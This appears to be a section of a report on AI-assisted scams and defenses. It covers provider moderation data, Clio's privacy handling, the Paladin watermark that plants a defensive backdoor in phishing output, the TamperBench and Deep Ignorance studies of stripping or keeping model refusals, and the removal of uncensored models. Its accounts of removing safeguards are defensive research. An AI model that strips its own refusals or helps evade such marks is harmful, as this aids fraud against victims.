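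OpenAI also publishes data on its moderation in the European Union, including the type of violation and how the company detected it. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the data cover ChatGPT and four other services. They don't cover the API, which much of the scam software uses. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions over one piece of content, so the totals aren't a count of banned scammers.

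A fault in an account system can also wrongly suspend many people at once. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) reproduces a June 5 notice in which OpenAI said an "issue" had incorrectly suspended some accounts. The company restored access the same day and did not link the fault to scam detection.

A provider could estimate how often its fraud bans are wrong, without waiting for appeals, by having a second reviewer check a random sample of them. If 10 out of 500 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, and the true rate would probably be between roughly 1% and 4%. If the provider published that estimate with the number of fraud bans, outsiders would learn much more than they would from a single total for all bans.

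### Privacy and missing records

To find a pattern across accounts, a provider has to process the conversations of many honest people. In ordinary research runs, Clio instructs its models to leave out private details. It then discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. Safety runs skip those last two steps and can link results to individual accounts, because they are meant to find offenders. Anthropic lets only a small number of authorized staff see these results.

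Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's summaries can leak a user's private details. They tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats. Anthropic has acknowledged the risk and is working to reduce it.

Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, which a hospital or law firm may have good reason to want. Anthropic leaves trusted organizations with these agreements out of Clio's safety runs. A provider can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens, but it can't summarize or cluster the conversations later. The covert platform for virologists used a service that kept no records to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans.

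A provider could offer this privacy only to customers whose business it has verified. It could also ask to keep counts of messages, end users and classifier alerts, but not the message text. For the dating apps, even a count of messages would have shown a very busy automated service.

### Fiction writers, researchers and potential victims

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The two mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often wrongly flagged résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

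The classifiers also missed some fiction that the model rated as concerning. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of these disagreements may instead be errors in the model's ratings.

A novelist writing about a romance scam may ask for the same affectionate messages as a scammer, but the two are easier to tell apart over weeks of use. The novelist is likely to revise the same scenes and refer to a plot, while the scammer pastes in replies from many strangers and asks for answers to send back.

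Fraud researchers can look even more like criminals. Çetin and colleagues sent hundreds of requests for phishing emails to test models' refusals, and those requests resemble automated abuse. Providers could register such researchers in advance. When Sumers and colleagues describe harmful behavior, they already separate "known red-teamers", people who test a system by attacking it, from other users.

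OpenAI says people ask ChatGPT millions of times a month whether a message they have received is a scam, and estimates that people use it to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for fraud. At three to one, a filter that flagged both groups would be wrong three times out of four. The estimate draws on internal signals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, so outsiders can't check it. If OpenAI has failed to recognize many scammers, the true ratio is lower.

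Mistakenly banning someone who is being scammed could harm them, because they could no longer ask the model for help. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT had helped people recognize every scam described in its October 2025 report and had advised them on how to stay safe.

Potential victims and scammers often word their requests differently. A potential victim asks whether a message is genuine, while a scammer asks for a reply that will keep the target interested. A victim who still believes in the romance may also ask for help with a reply, but usually writes to one person, whereas a scammer writes to dozens. When the provider can't tell what kind of user it is dealing with, it can have the model add a short warning about requests for money, which a victim may need and someone writing a novel can ignore.

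## Limiting scams from models outside a provider's control

When a scammer runs a downloaded open-weight model, the developer has no account to ban, no uploaded training file to inspect and no usage log to review. The developer can still build safeguards into the model before release. After that, other companies have to remove altered copies or catch the scam when it reaches the victim.

### What a defender loses

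*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily switch off the safety filters a developer publishes with an open-weight model. The developer also can't check who its users are or withdraw a faulty model. OpenAI ran GPT-4o itself, so it could withdraw an overly flattering update. It couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working.

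Investigators also have less evidence to work with. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), developers can't trace a particular case of misuse back to its source. Users can remove any label that identifies text as AI-written, which makes phishing harder to distinguish from genuine messages.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models mainly help well-resourced criminals, since running and tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This is less reassuring for scams than for other crimes, because moderately sized open models were capable enough to run a romance scam in the *Cheap Date?* simulations.

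### How Paladin marks phishing text

A developer can train a model to leave a hidden mark in any phishing text it writes. Pang, Meng and colleagues, in *Paladin*, published a method for this in September 2025 and presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects phishing requests and answers, and adds the mark to the answers.
2. It adds unmarked examples, including about 1,000 ordinary emails, so that the model learns not to mark everything.
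3. It fine-tunes the model on both sets and releases the result.
4. Someone who knows the mark checks suspicious emails for it.

This is a backdoor used for defense. A request for phishing is the signal, and the mark is the behavior it sets off.

Pang and colleagues tested two kinds of mark. One is an invisible character, which a program can find with a simple text search. The other is a slight shift in the model's choice of words. To detect it, a program compares how well the original and the marked model predict the email:

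$$d(y) = L_{\text{original}}(y) - L_{\text{marked}}(y)$$

Here $y$ is the email and $L$ is the next-token loss, which is low when a model assigns the text high probability. The further $d$ is from zero, the stronger the evidence of a mark.

Any mail service that knows the invisible character can search for it without access to the model, but scammers are more likely to learn of the mark if many companies know it. Checking word choice requires both the marked and unmarked versions of the model. The developer would have to keep the unmarked version private, or scammers would use it instead, so only the developer and partners it trusts could run the check. The check took roughly three to six minutes on test emails that the text search handled in under a second, and Pang and colleagues consider it impractical on a large scale.

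### Detection rates

Pang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training with rewards for correct marking. When a request contained the words "phishing email", the check on models given ordinary fine-tuning caught nearly all the phishing and rarely flagged a harmless email.

Real scammers have no reason to use those words. The table shows detection rates when the request described a phishing email without naming it. The ranges cover four sizes of the adapter that the researchers trained.

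| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.4–14.3% | 0.8–4.7% | 1.1–8.2% |
| Mark, pairs of answers | 44.2–92.1% | 82.3–98.8% | 35.3–42.7% |
| Mark, rewards | 29.2–42.5% | 37.1–54.7% | 29.9–36.4% |
| No mark; a language model judges the email | 81.3% | 81.7% | 43.6% |

The best result, for Llama 3 trained on pairs of answers, is misleading because those models put the mark on almost everything. In the main test, the check classified fewer than 20% of their harmless emails as harmless, so a mail filter that relied on the mark would block legitimate newsletters.

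Including disguised requests in the training helped. In Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning then gave detection rates of 47.6–52.3% with the invisible character and 74.8–84.5% with the shift in word choice. These rates are well below the accuracy of over 90% "across all scenarios" reported in the paper's abstract.

### How well the mark survives

Detection of the mark remained high, at 82% to 100%, with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Pang and colleagues also fine-tuned marked versions of the model on 250 unmarked phishing emails. Detection fell by more than 30 percentage points for the invisible character tied to the words "phishing email". It changed little for the other three combinations of signal and mark, but all three had started from lower rates.

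This was a small amount of tuning by someone who was not trying to remove the mark. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that scammers who know about a mark can easily remove it.

Even a durable watermark would only cover new models whose developers add it, and scammers can keep using the unmarked models they already have. A mail service could still use a reliable watermark as one of several signs of phishing, because checking for it takes almost no computation, but the service should not treat unmarked emails as safe.

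### Making refusals harder to remove

Researchers have also tried to make models' refusals survive further training. Papers proposing such defenses often report that they withstand thousands of training steps, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared models and defenses under the same conditions. They altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways, then scored from 0 to 1 how fully, specifically and convincingly the models complied with harmful requests. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a criminal has little use for a model that has lost its abilities.

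All 21 models, including five with published defenses, scored above 0.74 after the most effective alteration. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12. But the defended model's accuracy on the knowledge test was only about 18%, compared with 45% without the defense, partly because it often failed to answer in the requested format. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

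The researchers then applied seven defenses to three models, and most made little difference. Two defenses cut the Llama models' accuracy on the knowledge test from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the defended models still gave harmful answers after tampering. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as smaller ones.

Some defenses worked against weaker tampering. In a short training run where only 2% of the examples were harmful, a defense called Booster lowered one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. These defenses could help an honest company whose training file contains a few bad examples, but they would be much less effective against a scammer, who can train a downloaded model for longer.

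### Leaving harmful material out of training

Fine-tuning can easily bring back an ability that a model learned and then had suppressed, but teaching a model knowledge it never had takes much more training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. A program searched each document for words from a specialist list. The strictest version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of them, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of these documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

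The filtered models performed much worse than the others on the dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either.

Models trained on the filtered data could still answer questions about the removed material when the prompt included a document containing the answer. Filtering can fail even for biology, as it did in a test on gpt-oss cited by Casper and colleagues.

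Filtering also seems to work poorly for general behavior. O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies where models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

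### Why omission is unlikely to stop fraud

None of these studies tested filtering for fraud. Scammers mostly want ordinary writing from a model, such as a friendly reply, a translation or a polite reminder about a bill. A model trained on no text about scams could still write all of these, and the scammer would only have to add the false name or account number. To remove that ability, a developer would have to leave love letters, advertisements and business correspondence out of the training data, which would make the model useless to honest customers.

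A word list would not work well either, because scam messages use common words such as "account", "delivery" and "trust", whereas specialist biology has distinctive terms.

Training material is also much easier to get for fraud than for dangerous biology, because a scam group already has its own conversations with victims. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of collecting good examples could hold back someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They note that the biology dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

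Removing descriptions of scams from training data could do harm, because many of them are warnings. People ask chatbots whether a message is genuine, and a model that had never learned how advance-fee fraud works would give worse advice.

Filtering the training data might still keep a model from learning narrow technical parts of fraud, such as building a phishing site. But those skills overlap with ordinary web design and security work, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones.

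### What hosting sites can remove

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a set of international research recommendations, warns that prevention is not enough once a model's weights are public. A site that hosts models can remove altered versions or ban the people who upload them.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original uncensored models on public sites and 8,164 versions that others had redistributed. If the sites deleted only the originals, about 70% of the total would still be available, along with any copies people had already downloaded.

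Removals could still slow the spread, because a small share of producers make many of the models. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 8,608 uncensored models, 60% of which came from the top 5% of producers. A site that acted against those accounts would affect far more models than one that waited for complaints about each model, though some of the producers would probably move to another site.

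Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Tools that identify which model another was derived from could help. Checking one pair of models takes little compute, so a site could compare each new upload with the models it has already removed, though mapping the whole site would take millions of comparisons. The site would have to look for close matches, because thousands of legitimate models descend from the same originals.

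The site also has to decide which models to ban. This is easy for a model advertised for writing scam messages, but harder for a general uncensored model, because people also use them for fiction and security research, and the site can't see what people do with a model after downloading it.

### Detection by mail filters, messaging services and banks

It is unclear how much harder AI-written scams are to catch. Pang and colleagues argue that they are harder because they lack the spelling mistakes and clumsy style that older filters relied on. This fits the earlier finding that model-written phishing uses vocabulary closer to that of legitimate email.

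Pang and colleagues' own tests do not settle the question. ChatSpamDetector, a method that uses a language model to judge emails without a mark, caught about 80% of the phishing in the main test but also flagged many harmless emails. They did not try it on phishing written by people, so there is no detection rate for human-written phishing to compare with. Its low score for disguised requests to Qwen (43.6%) is also hard to interpret because Qwen both wrote and judged those emails. Qwen may have written convincing phishing or been a poor judge.

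Companies that handle messages and payments can avoid much of this problem by checking facts that do not depend on how a message is written. The table lists some possible checks.

| Company | What it could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | Whether the sender's address and links belong to the company named in the email | A criminal may have taken over the company's real account |
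| Messaging service | Whether new accounts contact many strangers and send them to the same website | Scammers can spread the work over many accounts |
| Bank | Whether the name on the receiving account matches the business, and whether payments to a new recipient keep growing | The victim may insist that the payment is genuine |

The bank has the last chance to stop the scam. Each message from the Date Bait network might have looked harmless to a filter, but a bank could have noticed a customer's growing payments to a stranger and called to ask about them. In the furniture shop's case, the bank could have warned customers that the account did not belong to the shop. Neither check depends on which model, if any, wrote the messages.

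Honest customers also make large payments to new recipients, for instance when they buy a car. A bank could delay an unusual payment for a few hours and ask what it is for, which would harm these customers much less than refusing the payment.

### The case for and against open release

Open-weight models are also useful for fighting fraud. Most methods for finding signs of harmful training inside a model came from experiments on open-weight models, because researchers need the weights to study hidden states. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's safety claims, and that organizations can run a model on their own computers when their data is sensitive. A bank could train a scam detector on its customers' messages without sending them to another company, and no provider would reject the training file for containing scams. Defenders could also adapt a model to languages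 that commercial developers neglect.

But open release can't be undone, and it gives up the account monitoring that exposed several of the scam networks described earlier. One person can also remove a model's refusals and share the modified model with thousands of others. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, which focuses on AI safety, and Z.AI, which releases open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the debate. They nevertheless acknowledge these risks in their framework and recommend stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones.

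Keeping one more ordinary chat model closed would probably do little to prevent fraud, because scammers can already download models that write fluent messages. The case for keeping a new model closed is stronger when it can do something that existing open models can't, such as running hundreds of convincing phone calls at once. Even then, keeping it closed might only delay misuse. Hossain and colleagues note that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

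Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, starting with access that the developer controls. During that stage, the developer could learn how people misuse the model, look for scams in the accounts that use it, and use the results to decide whether to publish the weights. They read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of a staged release.
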